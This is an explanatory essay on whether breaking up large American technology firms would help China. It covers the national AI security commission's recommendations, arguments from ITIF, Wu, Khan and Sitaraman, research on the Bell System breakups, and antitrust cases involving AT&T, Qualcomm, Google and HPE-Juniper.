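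The commission recommended public funding for shared computing for researchers, open data sets and up to ten regional technology clusters, each starting with about $50 million a year from public and private sources. It also proposed that the Pentagon quadruple its contracts with early-stage technology firms over five years and ask at least one newcomer to bid on each major programme. The executive summary and the Chapter 11 plan neither recommend nor oppose breakups, tighter limits on mergers or tougher antitrust enforcement.

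Some of this money could also have gone to the companies whose dominance worried the commissioners. They wanted the shared computing service to use private-sector technology and avoid the cost of building a government data centre. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing, so researchers without the companies' resources might have ended up renting computing power from them with public money. More researchers would then have had access to computing, but they would still have depended on the companies that owned it.

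NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said that even large technology firms could not be expected to "compete with the resources of China". The commissioners were arguing for public spending and a larger government role alongside the companies, but an opponent of breakups could use the same sentence to argue that American companies need to be as big as possible.

The commissioners also wrote in Chapter 11 that private AI development had "vastly outpaced federal policies and regulations", and that the effects of AI products on society and security had largely been an afterthought. The next pages propose no new rules, and instead explain how the government could become a better customer, develop regional clusters and encourage companies to donate $1 billion for education and research.

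The commissioners were more willing to restrict the government's own use of AI. They asked Congress to require federal agencies to assess new systems for their effects on civil rights and civil liberties, and wanted people harmed by government AI to be able to seek redress. They also recommended research on testing AI systems and assessing their risks. The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed parts of this but said protections should be in place before agencies deployed the systems widely. The commission did not recommend the binding limits on surveillance that activists had sought.

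In its executive summary, the commission asks the government to make data security a priority in "national data protection legislation". The United States had no national privacy law at the time, as Defense One (2021) noted, because members of Congress disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue companies and whether a federal law should preempt state ones. The commission does not take a side on either question in the summary.

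In these passages, the commissioners identified concentration and weak rules as problems, then proposed spending that few technology companies would oppose. They officially supported premise 1, that the United States and China compete in a technology that matters for security, but did not argue that a particular rule would slow American firms down. The passages do not support the charge that the commission told Congress to spare companies from regulation because of China.

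Still, treating AI policy as a contest with China gives opponents of regulation an argument. Paul Lekas, who worked for the commission and later joined a software trade group, told Northrop that the commission's work "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense". Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council objected to the race narrative for a different reason, saying it made no sense to condemn what China does with AI and also claim to be racing it, because in a race "two people are running to the same thing". Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that the competition was about values and that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use.

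### Where Schmidt went further

Schmidt had opposed breakups in 2019, while he was chairman, and he linked the subject more directly to China after the commission finished. In a 2022 interview with Axios, which Northrop quotes, he said that "the antitrust issue is a domestic issue" and that the real issue was "to compete against China and win". He wanted the government to talk with the industry about how to produce globally strong platforms. In Chapter 11, however, the commissioners credited places like Silicon Valley with making industry more competitive globally, partly by "sharpening domestic rivalry". If they are right, domestic antitrust enforcement could affect competition with China.

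Schmidt gave a fuller and more cautious version in his 2022 essay. He argued that a platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so each market tends to end up with a few large providers. He also argued that many countries will depend on platforms designed and hosted elsewhere, and that a hostile government could threaten to withdraw one in a crisis. He concluded that the United States was pursuing two aims, strategic dominance and a greater variety of companies at home, which "may push U.S. development in opposing directions".

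This account gives a reason for premise 2 that the commission's report lacks. If only a few platforms can succeed worldwide, it matters which country they come from. But Schmidt did not show that a particular breakup would cause users to switch to a Chinese platform, and he wrote only that the two aims "may" conflict. He spoke more directly about competition in his interview with Axios on the report's release, citing the rivalry between Apple's and Google's phone systems as one that helped innovation.

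### The complaints about conflicts of interest

Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all competed for federal cloud-computing contracts, and people from all four helped to write recommendations on how much technology the government should buy. VentureBeat reported that Moore, of Google, and Horvitz, of Microsoft, abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 2 concerned the foundations of future defence, and chapter 11 contained the warnings about market concentration. The two men therefore did not vote on spending that might benefit their employers, but they also did not vote on criticism of their industry's structure.

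Schmidt had broader interests, including about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2022, although he had held no position there since 2020. According to Northrop, he was chairman of an AI company that Google had spun off, an investor in another, and a board member of Rebellion Defense, an AI company with a $1.5 million Air Force contract. He had helped fund America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investor in critical technologies, whose chief executive was his fellow commissioner Gilman Louie. The fund said that Schmidt had no role in its investment decisions.

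Complaints about Schmidt's advisory work predate the commission. He began chairing the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016. Roma Laster, the official who monitored the board for conflicts of interest, objected after he reportedly asked whether a project that used Amazon's cloud had considered another provider. She feared he was hinting at Google. The Pentagon removed her from the board in 2017. Schmidt declined to comment on ProPublica's account of the incident.

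Northrop found no evidence that Google or the companies Schmidt invested in received special treatment. A spokesperson told her that commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies or contracts and withdrew from discussions when they saw a conflict of interest. Another spokesperson said that Schmidt followed all applicable legal and ethical rules. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who had worked with him on China policy, called him "100 percent sincere".

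An adviser who is sincere and follows the rules can still persuade the government, without ever mentioning a contract, that it needs much more of what his industry sells. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, was more concerned about secrecy and one investor's influence over federal policy. It sued the commission for access to its meetings and records, and a judge ordered the commission to make them more accessible. EPIC obtained hundreds of pages, including a presentation to the commission that called mass surveillance "a killer application for deep learning" and treated it as one reason for China's success. The presentation was not a recommendation, but the public could judge it only because of the lawsuit.

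In March 2021, four commissioners told two House subcommittees that they had "operated in a transparent manner" (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021, *Joint Written Testimony*). They did not mention the lawsuit. John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, later described the commission as unusually aggressive about working behind closed doors.

### What became of the commission's work

The commissioners also drafted bills and executive orders for officials to adopt. By June 2022, Congress and the president had enacted 54 pieces of legislation that the commission wrote, according to Northrop. One early success was a task force to plan the shared computing service, which Congress included in the previous year's defence act. The report also heavily influenced the large bill on competition with China that Congress was then negotiating. The count shows that Congress welcomed the commission's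 drafting, but it does not measure how important each piece of legislation was.

In 2020 Schmidt assembled a separate China Strategy Group to advise the next administration, and two of its members, including Matheny, later joined the Biden administration. In March 2022 Politico reported that more than a dozen employees of the White House science office had past links to Schmidt, and that his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, was indirectly paying two of the office's staff. Schmidt Futures replied that 20 organisations had pooled money to help a "chronically underfunded" office.

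When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit, to continue its work outside government. Its stated purpose was to strengthen "America's long-term competitiveness" in AI and other technologies. Unlike the commission, it had no deadline and no members chosen by Congress. Schmidt took the idea from a project Henry Kissinger set up with Nelson Rockefeller during the Cold War. About a dozen of the commission's staff moved to the new organisation, and Bajraktari became its chief executive. Its board of advisers included Work and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission.

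The commission's largest request was for more public funding of AI research, and most of that increase never arrived. The commissioners had proposed the funding as their main way of spreading AI research beyond a few large companies. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion that the doubling plan required for that year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. By comparison, private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

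## Would breaking up large technology firms help China?

Federal research funding is far below what the commission wanted, and private companies pay for most American work on AI. The most serious defence of large firms starts from that fact. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made this argument in several forms since 2018. He defends large firms on economic grounds, so his case does not depend on whether Facebook's values are better than the Chinese government's.

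### The case for size

ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024) argues that the American government is too indebted to match Chinese subsidies, so the contest will be mainly between American companies spending their own money and Chinese companies with state backing. ITIF reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent more on research and development (R&D) in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms. According to ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025), the five largest American technology companies now spend over $150 billion a year on R&D, more than any country except the United States and China.

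Those totals alone do not show that breakups would reduce research, because separate companies could in principle spend the same money. ITIF argues that they would spend it less effectively, because a large company spreads the cost of research over more sales and can afford risky projects that would ruin a small one. It accepts that many smaller firms might produce more patents in total and might even invest similar amounts, but it thinks they would struggle to pool the money for one very expensive project. Its example is quantum computing, in which Google invested for years, with results that made it easier for smaller companies to find investors.

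ITIF's example from AI is weaker. To show how much computing power the technology needs, it cites a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in data centres and energy. But those are three separately owned companies pooling their money, which is what ITIF says smaller firms find hard to do. (None of the three is small, of course.)

Atkinson also argues from history. *Who Wins After U.S. Antitrust Regulators Attack?* (Atkinson and Lind, 2018) describes two cases in which American antitrust enforcement helped foreign companies. In 1952, under pressure from regulators, AT&T licensed the transistor to 35 companies for $25,000. A small, struggling Japanese company could afford the fee and grew into Sony. The Justice Department later required RCA, the leader in colour television, to license its patents to American competitors for free, but let it charge foreign ones. RCA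 relied on licensing income, so it licensed the technology mainly to Japanese manufacturers, who soon took over the American market.

Neither case was a breakup. The RCA remedy gave the company a reason to deal with foreigners, and an order with different terms might not have done so. Atkinson and Lind acknowledge that the transistor licence also helped Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor, the predecessor of Intel.

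Atkinson and Lind also give an example that supports CCIA's complaint that merger limits restrain American buyers but not foreign ones. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, made the chipmaker NXP sell its radio-frequency power business before it could buy an American rival, Freescale. An investment company with Chinese government backing bought the business. NXP is Dutch, however, so it is doubtful that the sale transferred what they call "critical U.S. technology capabilities". The sale does show that an antitrust remedy can benefit China if nobody checks who the buyer is. Atkinson and Lind want the Commerce Department involved in such decisions, which would address the problem without exempting large companies from antitrust law.

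### Which companies would the argument protect?

Atkinson (2026), in *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*, is much more pessimistic. He thinks the United States can no longer win against China and can only avoid losing. He wants economic policy to put "national power industries" ahead of market efficiency and redistribution. These industries make weapons or products with both military and civilian uses, or supply or support industries that do. He lists semiconductors and AI among the industries China aims to lead. Toys, cosmetics and retail are not national power industries, because losing them would create no serious vulnerability.

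On that test, the case for protecting a large technology company differs between its parts. Amazon's cloud computing business would presumably qualify, but its retail business would not. It is unclear whether a social network would. Ordering Amazon to separate the two businesses would harm a national power industry only if the cloud business depended on the retail business's money or data, and Atkinson's 2026 paper does not say whether it does.

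He also writes that markets produce the capabilities a country needs "only by luck and happenstance", because investors may earn more elsewhere. This is in tension with ITIF's claim that the research budgets of large companies directly strengthen national security. A company that earns its money from advertising has good reason to spend its research budget on better advertising. Atkinson proposes that the government support strategic industries, which it could do whether or not it broke up Facebook.

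### The lesson of Japan

The law professor Tim Wu replied to Facebook in *Don't Fall for Facebook's 'China Argument'* (The New York Times, December 2018), comparing the company's position to a policy that Japan had tried. In the 1970s and early 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States in technology. The Japanese government supported national champions such as NEC, which competed with IBM in mainframe computers. The American government instead put IBM through a 13-year antitrust investigation and trial, and in 1984 it broke AT&T into eight pieces.

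Wu agrees that this weakened some of the most powerful American technology companies at a key moment. But he argues that other companies could then grow without fear that a monopolist would crush them. Microsoft and Lotus built a software industry, Apple sold personal computers, and CompuServe and America Online moved into online services. Japan kept promoting mainframes and supercomputers and never broke up its telephone monopoly, NTT. It largely missed the revolutions in software, personal computers and the internet.

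ITIF, by contrast, says that the threat of a breakup made IBM's leaders timid and distracted them from the competition, and that the company is now much diminished. Both accounts could be true, since Wu is concerned with how the country did and ITIF with how IBM did. Wu also emphasises software and online services, in which American newcomers led the world, while ITIF emphasises televisions and telephone equipment, in which foreign companies took over. The success of software companies such as Lotus would do little to reassure a policymaker who needed the country to keep making telephone equipment.

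A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of antitrust. Japan and the United States differed in many other ways that could have mattered to a software start-up, including their languages and the size of their home markets. Wu's history is good evidence that a country can weaken its champions and still stay ahead, but weaker evidence that weakening them is what kept it ahead.

### How large firms could make a country weaker

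Ganesh Sitaraman and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argue that concentration could damage American security, mainly because a dominant firm has little reason to invent something that would replace its own products. Economists call this the replacement effect and associate it with Kenneth Arrow. The opposite view, that monopoly profits pay for research, is usually associated with Joseph Schumpeter.

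Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, argues that national champions can hold innovation back, using a standard example from AT&T. An engineer at Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm, developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would use the telephone less if someone might record their calls.

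In 2024 Khan said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Lina Khan* that monopolists can be quite good at incremental improvements, while breakthroughs have historically come from outsiders. Her example from AI is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google developed in 2017. Khan (2025) writes in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* that the technology was "largely underutilized" until researchers left for other companies. The example supports her claim about who exploits a breakthrough, but it also shows a very large company producing one, so ITIF could fairly cite it too.

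Concentration also risks making supply fragile. Khan told the Council that an explosion at a single factory in Louisiana had stopped American production of a type of gunpowder that key weapons need. The number of major defence contractors had fallen from more than fifty in the 1990s to five. Sitaraman expects the Pentagon to become just as dependent on a few technology companies, and cites a government audit that found no competition for 67 percent of 183 major weapons contracts.

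Michael Froman, the Council's president, pressed Khan on this, saying that Europe has dozens of defence contractors and twelve air defence systems to America's three, yet cannot produce them at scale. Khan replied that senior American defence officials were worried about consolidation. Froman's example suggests that having more suppliers protects against the failure of one but can leave each too small to expand in an emergency. It doesn't show which risk is greater in cloud computing, where a few American suppliers already operate at enormous scale.

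Sitaraman's remaining argument is that Beijing can pressure companies that do business in China by threatening to close its market to any that displease it. In 2020, he noted, Apple made its phones there, Amazon ran one of the largest cloud services in the country, and Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government. If a few companies dominate an industry and all of them want Chinese customers, Beijing can pressure most of the industry at once. With many companies, some would probably avoid China, and Beijing would not have this leverage over them. The Heritage Foundation likewise denies that Google, Apple and Amazon are national champions, partly because of their entanglement with the Chinese Communist Party.

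Sitaraman admits that the reverse is possible. A rich monopolist could do without China, while small companies with thin profits might be desperate for Chinese customers. He rejects this because the large companies had not given up the Chinese market, but that does not show how smaller ones would behave. The mechanism also applies to Facebook, which China had blocked, only insofar as the company kept trying to get in.

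Sitaraman wants breakups to come with much more public research money, because he does not expect competition alone to pay for advanced research. He also suggests a public pool of data, in response to the claim that only large companies have enough data to train AI. He thinks the companies would remain rich, since Facebook would have billions of users even without Instagram and WhatsApp. ITIF assumes the public money will not come, and the record since 2021 gives that assumption some support. If Congress ordered breakups without providing the money, the results would not fully test his proposal.

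### What happened when the government acted against Bell

Economists have studied the two largest antitrust interventions against the Bell System, the group of companies that AT&T controlled. Bell provided most American telephone service, made most of the equipment, and owned Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor. It is a hard test for supporters of antitrust action because intervention put so much research at risk.

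In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T kept the manufacturer but had to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of other industries. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared these patents with closely matched patents from other owners, counting how often later inventors cited each group as a sign of how much new work built on it.

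Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in a working paper with the same title, reported that the decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Over the first five years, follow-on innovation by other companies rose by 17 percent. It rose by 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but by only about 6 percent among large, old companies. Bell built less on its own patents, but the decline was too small to cancel the gain.

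The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a competitor with free access to the patents had nobody to sell to. The decree therefore did little to increase competition in telecommunications, the industry that prompted the lawsuit.

The 1984 breakup removed that obstacle by separating the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell, which left them free to buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had been active with patents in 6,144 related groups in which it had not. The two sets followed nearly the same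 trend until the breakup was announced in 1982, which makes it more likely that the breakup caused the difference that followed.

| Outcome, 1982–1990 | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Patents by American inventors in Bell's fields | up 19% (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%) |
| The same, leaving out Bell and its successors | up 21% |
| Patents by Bell's successors | down 24% |
| Highly cited patents by Bell's successors | up 37% |

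The increase in the first row was about 1,065 patents a year. Most of it came from companies that already had patents, and just over a third from companies that had none. The industry's research spending also rose, so companies were probably doing more than filing extra patent applications. A similar pattern followed the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, when patents in oil-related technologies rose by about 15 percent.

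To estimate how Bell would have fared without the breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared its patent record with a weighted average of similar companies' records. IBM made up nearly half of the average used for total patents. The government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell breakup, so IBM may have been recovering in those years, which would exaggerate Bell's decline. The estimated increase in highly cited patents uses a different mix of companies, in which IBM has little weight.

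These results count against ITIF's claim that the breakup ruined Bell Laboratories, at least up to 1990. They don't settle its other claim, that foreign companies came to dominate the telephone equipment market. The main estimates count only inventors living in the United States. When Watzinger and Schnitzer added foreign inventors, they found that those inventors' American patents had also increased, though some may have covered products that companies such as Ericsson already sold at home. A breakup can therefore satisfy Wu by increasing American innovation and still worry Atkinson by increasing foreign competition.

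The 1984 breakup is also a closer precedent for some modern proposals than for others. Bell controlled the local lines that every rival needed to reach customers. The nearest equivalent is a company that runs an app store or marketplace and also competes in it, an arrangement the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have forbidden. Instagram and Facebook are similar businesses, so the Bell results give much less guidance about separating them.

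### Frontier AI

These percentages do not transfer directly to frontier AI. Making telephones after 1984 required a factory and permission to connect to the network, but a company training a leading AI model must spend a very large sum before it has anything to sell. ITIF put the computing cost of a model like GPT-4, which dates from 2023, far above $100 million. Patents are also a poor guide here because they do not measure a model's abilities.

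Khan conceded to the Council that some AI markets have such enormous fixed costs that competition would not mean a hundred companies. She thinks the few companies in such a market should still have to compete fairly and should not be able to shut out new competitors. Her position leaves room for firms big enough to train frontier models. But it conflicts with ITIF's view when a company pays for AI with profits from a monopoly in another business, such as search, because successful antitrust action might reduce those profits.

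In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well and reportedly cost a fraction of what American companies spent. Khan, who had just left office, called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine". American companies had more money and computing power, and the US government had banned sales of the best chips to China, yet DeepSeek had seemingly challenged them "on the cheap". She concluded that the American companies had grown complacent by buying some competitors and shutting out others. She compared them to Boeing, whose status as a national champion probably helped it win approval to absorb its last American rival in 1997. In her view, that merger contributed significantly to Boeing's later safety problems.

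In *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, the economist Mark Jamison (2025) drew the opposite lesson. He argued that a newcomer had just overcome barriers that the Biden administration supposedly thought insurmountable, and that this was hardly evidence of a monopoly. His argument weakens the case for a breakup because it suggests that the large companies had not shut out competitors. But it also weakens the case for national champions, because if a newcomer can come close to the leading models for much less money, the country depends less on its largest companies.

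Brookings added that DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic were all start-ups when they made their breakthroughs. In its *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends* (2025), ITIF accepts that competition among model developers is flourishing but partly credits their partnerships with large technology companies. If ITIF is right, larger companies helped pay for the start-ups' breakthroughs, and the effect of a breakup on AI would depend on whether the separated companies could still finance such partnerships. The Bell studies cannot show whether they could.

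### China's campaign against its own platforms

China acted against its own technology giants, although the companies' argument depended on it leaving them alone. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, days before the shares were due to begin trading. The following April the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. In July 2021 the regulator blocked a merger of two game-streaming companies that Tencent backed, and ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music rights.

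The pressure eased from 2022, when China's leaders began promising support for platform companies. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and Tencent's payments company and said they would return to routine supervision. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

Sheryl Sandberg correctly predicted that China would not break up its technology giants, since regulators never split up Alibaba or Tencent. But the broader claim that China shields its giants from antitrust action while America attacks its own was wrong for at least those years.

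Beijing may have had reasons for its antitrust campaign other than a faith in competition like Khan's. The AI Now Institute notes that the state may have been using antitrust law to regain control of private companies and align their plans with its own. Khan hinted at this too, saying that unchecked monopoly power "can rival that of the state". The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that China used the campaign to push its platforms toward core technologies such as AI and driverless cars.

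If Zhang is right, the campaign partly supports Atkinson's view that governments should favour strategic industries over others, but not the idea that every large technology company is strategic. Chinese leaders later eased the campaign, perhaps because they thought they had gone too far, but they were also dealing with a weak economy after the pandemic and a property slump. The easing is therefore poor evidence that antitrust enforcement had held Chinese companies back.

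## Have courts and enforcers spared firms for the sake of national security?

American antitrust statutes contain no general national security defence. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, and section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A company that has broken either law cannot escape liability by proving that the armed forces need it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Congress has made narrow exceptions, mainly for government-sponsored agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act. Some AI companies now want an exemption so that they can agree to slow down.

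A security claim can still affect a case at several points:

- Enforcers decide whether to sue, and they may decide that a company is too important to sue. No judge reviews that choice.
- During a case, other departments can put their views before the judge as evidence. The Justice Department can also file a statement of interest in a lawsuit to which it is not a party.
- A judge who is choosing a remedy, or deciding whether to pause one during an appeal, considers the public interest. The Supreme Court weighed national security under that heading in 2008, in a dispute over the Navy's sonar training.
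- The Justice Department can settle. A judge must then decide whether the terms are in the public interest, but cannot make the department continue the lawsuit.

### The Defense Department's plea for AT&T

The Justice Department sued in 1974 to break up AT&T's Bell System, and the trial began in January 1981. That summer AT&T offered the judge, Harold Greene, a study in which the Defense Department opposed the government's lawsuit. The department concluded that separating local from long-distance service would seriously harm national defence, and that it needed Bell to continue as "a regulated ... monopoly". This Cold War argument was not about China, but Facebook would later argue much the same thing, that the country was safer because one company was so large.

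Greene held a hearing on the study's origins and described what he learned in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981). AT&T's employees had not written the study, but they had met Defense officials at least three times, handed over a box of materials and given their opinions on the effects of various breakups. The department relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical content, and nobody there made a serious attempt to check it. The officials had not approached any telecommunications company that favoured a breakup, and AT&T was the only company they allowed to comment on the draft.

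Greene admitted the study as evidence because the Defense Department had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. He did not blame AT&T for assisting when asked, but he criticised the Defense officials for directly helping the defendant in a case that their own government was bringing. He also told AT&T's lawyers to stop suggesting that the Justice Department did not speak for the United States.

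The argument had been more successful in 1956. Greene noted that the consent decree of that year, which let AT&T keep Western Electric, rested at least partly on similar defence considerations. By 1981 William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was in charge of the case. He had promised to litigate it "to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases*. The Defense Department had prepared the study for him, but he continued the case, and the White House did not order him to stop.

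In January 1982, a few months after Greene refused to dismiss the case, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. Those companies made up about two-thirds of its assets, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AT&T Breakup*. The final terms required the separated companies to keep a single point of contact for national security emergencies, which met part of the Defense Department's concern without preserving the monopoly. Because the two sides settled, Greene never had to decide after a full trial whether the security risk outweighed the benefit to competition.

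### Qualcomm and 5G

Qualcomm makes the modem chips that connect phones to mobile networks, and it owns patents that phone makers cannot avoid using. The FTC sued the company in 2017. In May 2019 Judge Lucy Koh ruled that Qualcomm's licensing practices were illegal. She ordered it to renegotiate its licences worldwide and barred it from requiring customers to license its patents before buying its chips. She refused to suspend the order while Qualcomm appealed, as Law360's *FTC Facing Qualcomm Alone as Trump Admin Turns on Case* (2019) reported.

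Qualcomm asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to suspend it instead, and the Justice Department sided with the company against the FTC. *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) came with sworn declarations from Ellen Lord, an under secretary of defense, and Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer. Both were concerned about 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks.

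Lord reasoned that a measure that substantially reduced Qualcomm's revenue would leave the company less to spend on research and on helping to set 5G standards, and that China would fill the gap. Chinese companies, including Huawei, were already much more active in the standards bodies than they had been for earlier generations of mobile technology, and the standards chosen there would matter for decades. Chinese dominance would increase the risk of espionage, because Chinese law requires companies to support the country's intelligence services. Everett doubted that any other American company could take Qualcomm's place.

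Lord and Everett explained more steps of the China argument than Facebook or its trade group had, but Lord did not estimate how much research Qualcomm would cut. She also objected only to measures that "inappropriately" limited the company, which left open whether Koh's order was one of them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on Qualcomm. Its brief to the appeals court, *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, warned of the dangers of "placing the nation's trust in a single firm".

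The Justice Department devoted most of its statement to arguing that Koh had misread antitrust law. It also raised security as part of the public interest, arguing that even a risk to security was "reason enough not to enforce the remedy immediately". In August 2019 the appeals court paused part of the order. Law360's *FTC Goes Toe to Toe to Toe With Qualcomm, DOJ* (2020) credited the department with helping to persuade the court. The department had made the antitrust and security arguments in the same filing, so the pause alone does not show how much the security claim contributed.

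A year later the appeals court reversed Koh's ruling entirely, finding that Qualcomm's practices did not violate antitrust law. The FTC decided in March 2021 not to seek Supreme Court review, which ended the case. At most, the security claim helped Qualcomm win a delay. The delay was valuable because the company never had to comply with the parts of the order that the court had paused.

### Google without the government's support

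In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department asked him to make the company sell its Chrome browser and share data with competitors, and to leave open the possibility of making it sell its Android operating system. In *DOJ's sweeping remedies would harm America's economy and technological leadership*, published in April 2025 as the hearing on remedies approached, Google described a "fiercely competitive global race with China" and said the proposals would hamper its work on AI. It also said that splitting off Chrome and Android would create cybersecurity "and even national security risks".

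Google's lawyers emphasized other arguments in *Defendant's Proposed Conclusions of Law* (2025), which they filed after the hearing. Under its dozens of headings, they object that the remedies have too little connection to the illegal conduct, that the wording is vague, and that selling Chrome would be technically complex and destroy value. Several headings concern harm to innovation, but none mentions China or national security.

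Google raised security in court, mainly by claiming that it could best protect Chrome and its users' data. The Justice Department (2025) replied under the heading "National Security Is The Purview Of The Executive Branch, Not Google". It noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had acknowledged at the hearing that he did not speak for the United States on the subject. Pichai had also agreed that other American companies could run a browser and keep data secure. The department planned to check any buyer of Chrome, and any company receiving Google's data, for security risks.

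The Justice Department compared Google's warnings with AT&T's and noted that AT&T, unlike Google, had the Defense Department's support. It also reminded Mehta that judges normally defer to the executive on national security. Such deference would have helped Qualcomm in 2019, when the executive supported the company, but it worked against Google in 2025.

Mehta refused in September 2025 to order the sale of Chrome. He concluded that a sale would go beyond the conduct he had found illegal, which mostly concerned agreements to distribute Google's search engine, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*. He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", Michigan Public (2025) reported. Those reasons resemble those in Google's legal filing and have little to do with its public warning about China. He ordered Google to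 share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying device makers to install its products as long as the deals were not exclusive.

Google appealed in January 2026. *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), by a company vice president, argued that people use Google because they want to and that Mehta had overlooked intense competition. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals in February, Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. They want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked for a hearing as early as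 9 December 2026, so the case was still undecided at the start of that month.

In September 2026 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising technology business and restricted the company's conduct instead, although she had found that the business too was an illegal monopoly. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that two judges had now left Google with its "competitive weapons". Both decisions can be explained without competition with China. American courts have been wary of breaking up monopolists since at least 2001, when an appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft and asked for stronger proof that the illegal conduct had created the company's dominance.

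### HPE, Juniper and the intelligence agencies

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, behind Cisco. The Justice Department sued to block the merger in January 2025, then settled in June, less than two weeks before trial. Axios reported that intelligence officials had pressed the department to settle because they wanted a stronger American competitor to Huawei.

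Twelve states and the District of Columbia intervened and obtained documents and testimony about the negotiations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), by Judge P. Casey Pitts, describes what they found. Officials in the Antitrust Division wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business and had rejected its weaker offers. HPE had hired three lobbyists with connections to the Trump administration, and one of them, Arthur Schwartz, focused on the CIA and the Defense Department.

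On 21 May 2025, Schwartz and HPE's chief operating officer met the deputy director of the CIA and the Pentagon's head of policy. Schwartz later spoke to the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, who in 2022 had signed one of the letters urging Congress not to weaken the technology industry. At a meeting on 5 June, Gail Slater, who then led the Antitrust Division, told HPE she disagreed that creating national champions through mergers would make the country more secure.

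HPE then took its case to her superiors. It later told the court it had worried that the division "was not taking the national security benefits of the transaction seriously". On 18 June the department's chief of staff discussed with HPE those benefits, the lawsuit and the risk that an activist investor would target the company. Around the same time, Ratcliffe and other intelligence officials expressed support for HPE. By 27 June HPE had a settlement. The company agreed to sell Instant On, a small business with about 0.1 percent of the market in question, and to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor.

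The department fired two of Slater's deputies the next month, and she resigned in February 2026. One of the deputies, William Rinner, was one of the lawyers on the department's 2019 statement supporting Qualcomm, so he did not oppose security arguments on principle.

The department also faced pressures other than security. The other deputy testified that Slater had said a second lobbyist threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the settlement. HPE had also offered to invest billions of dollars in the United States, though the final terms did not include this. The government might have lost at trial, because the merged company would have had about 27 percent of the market, below the 30 percent at which courts usually presume a merger illegal. Nobody has shown that the department would have refused the settlement without the intelligence officials' support.

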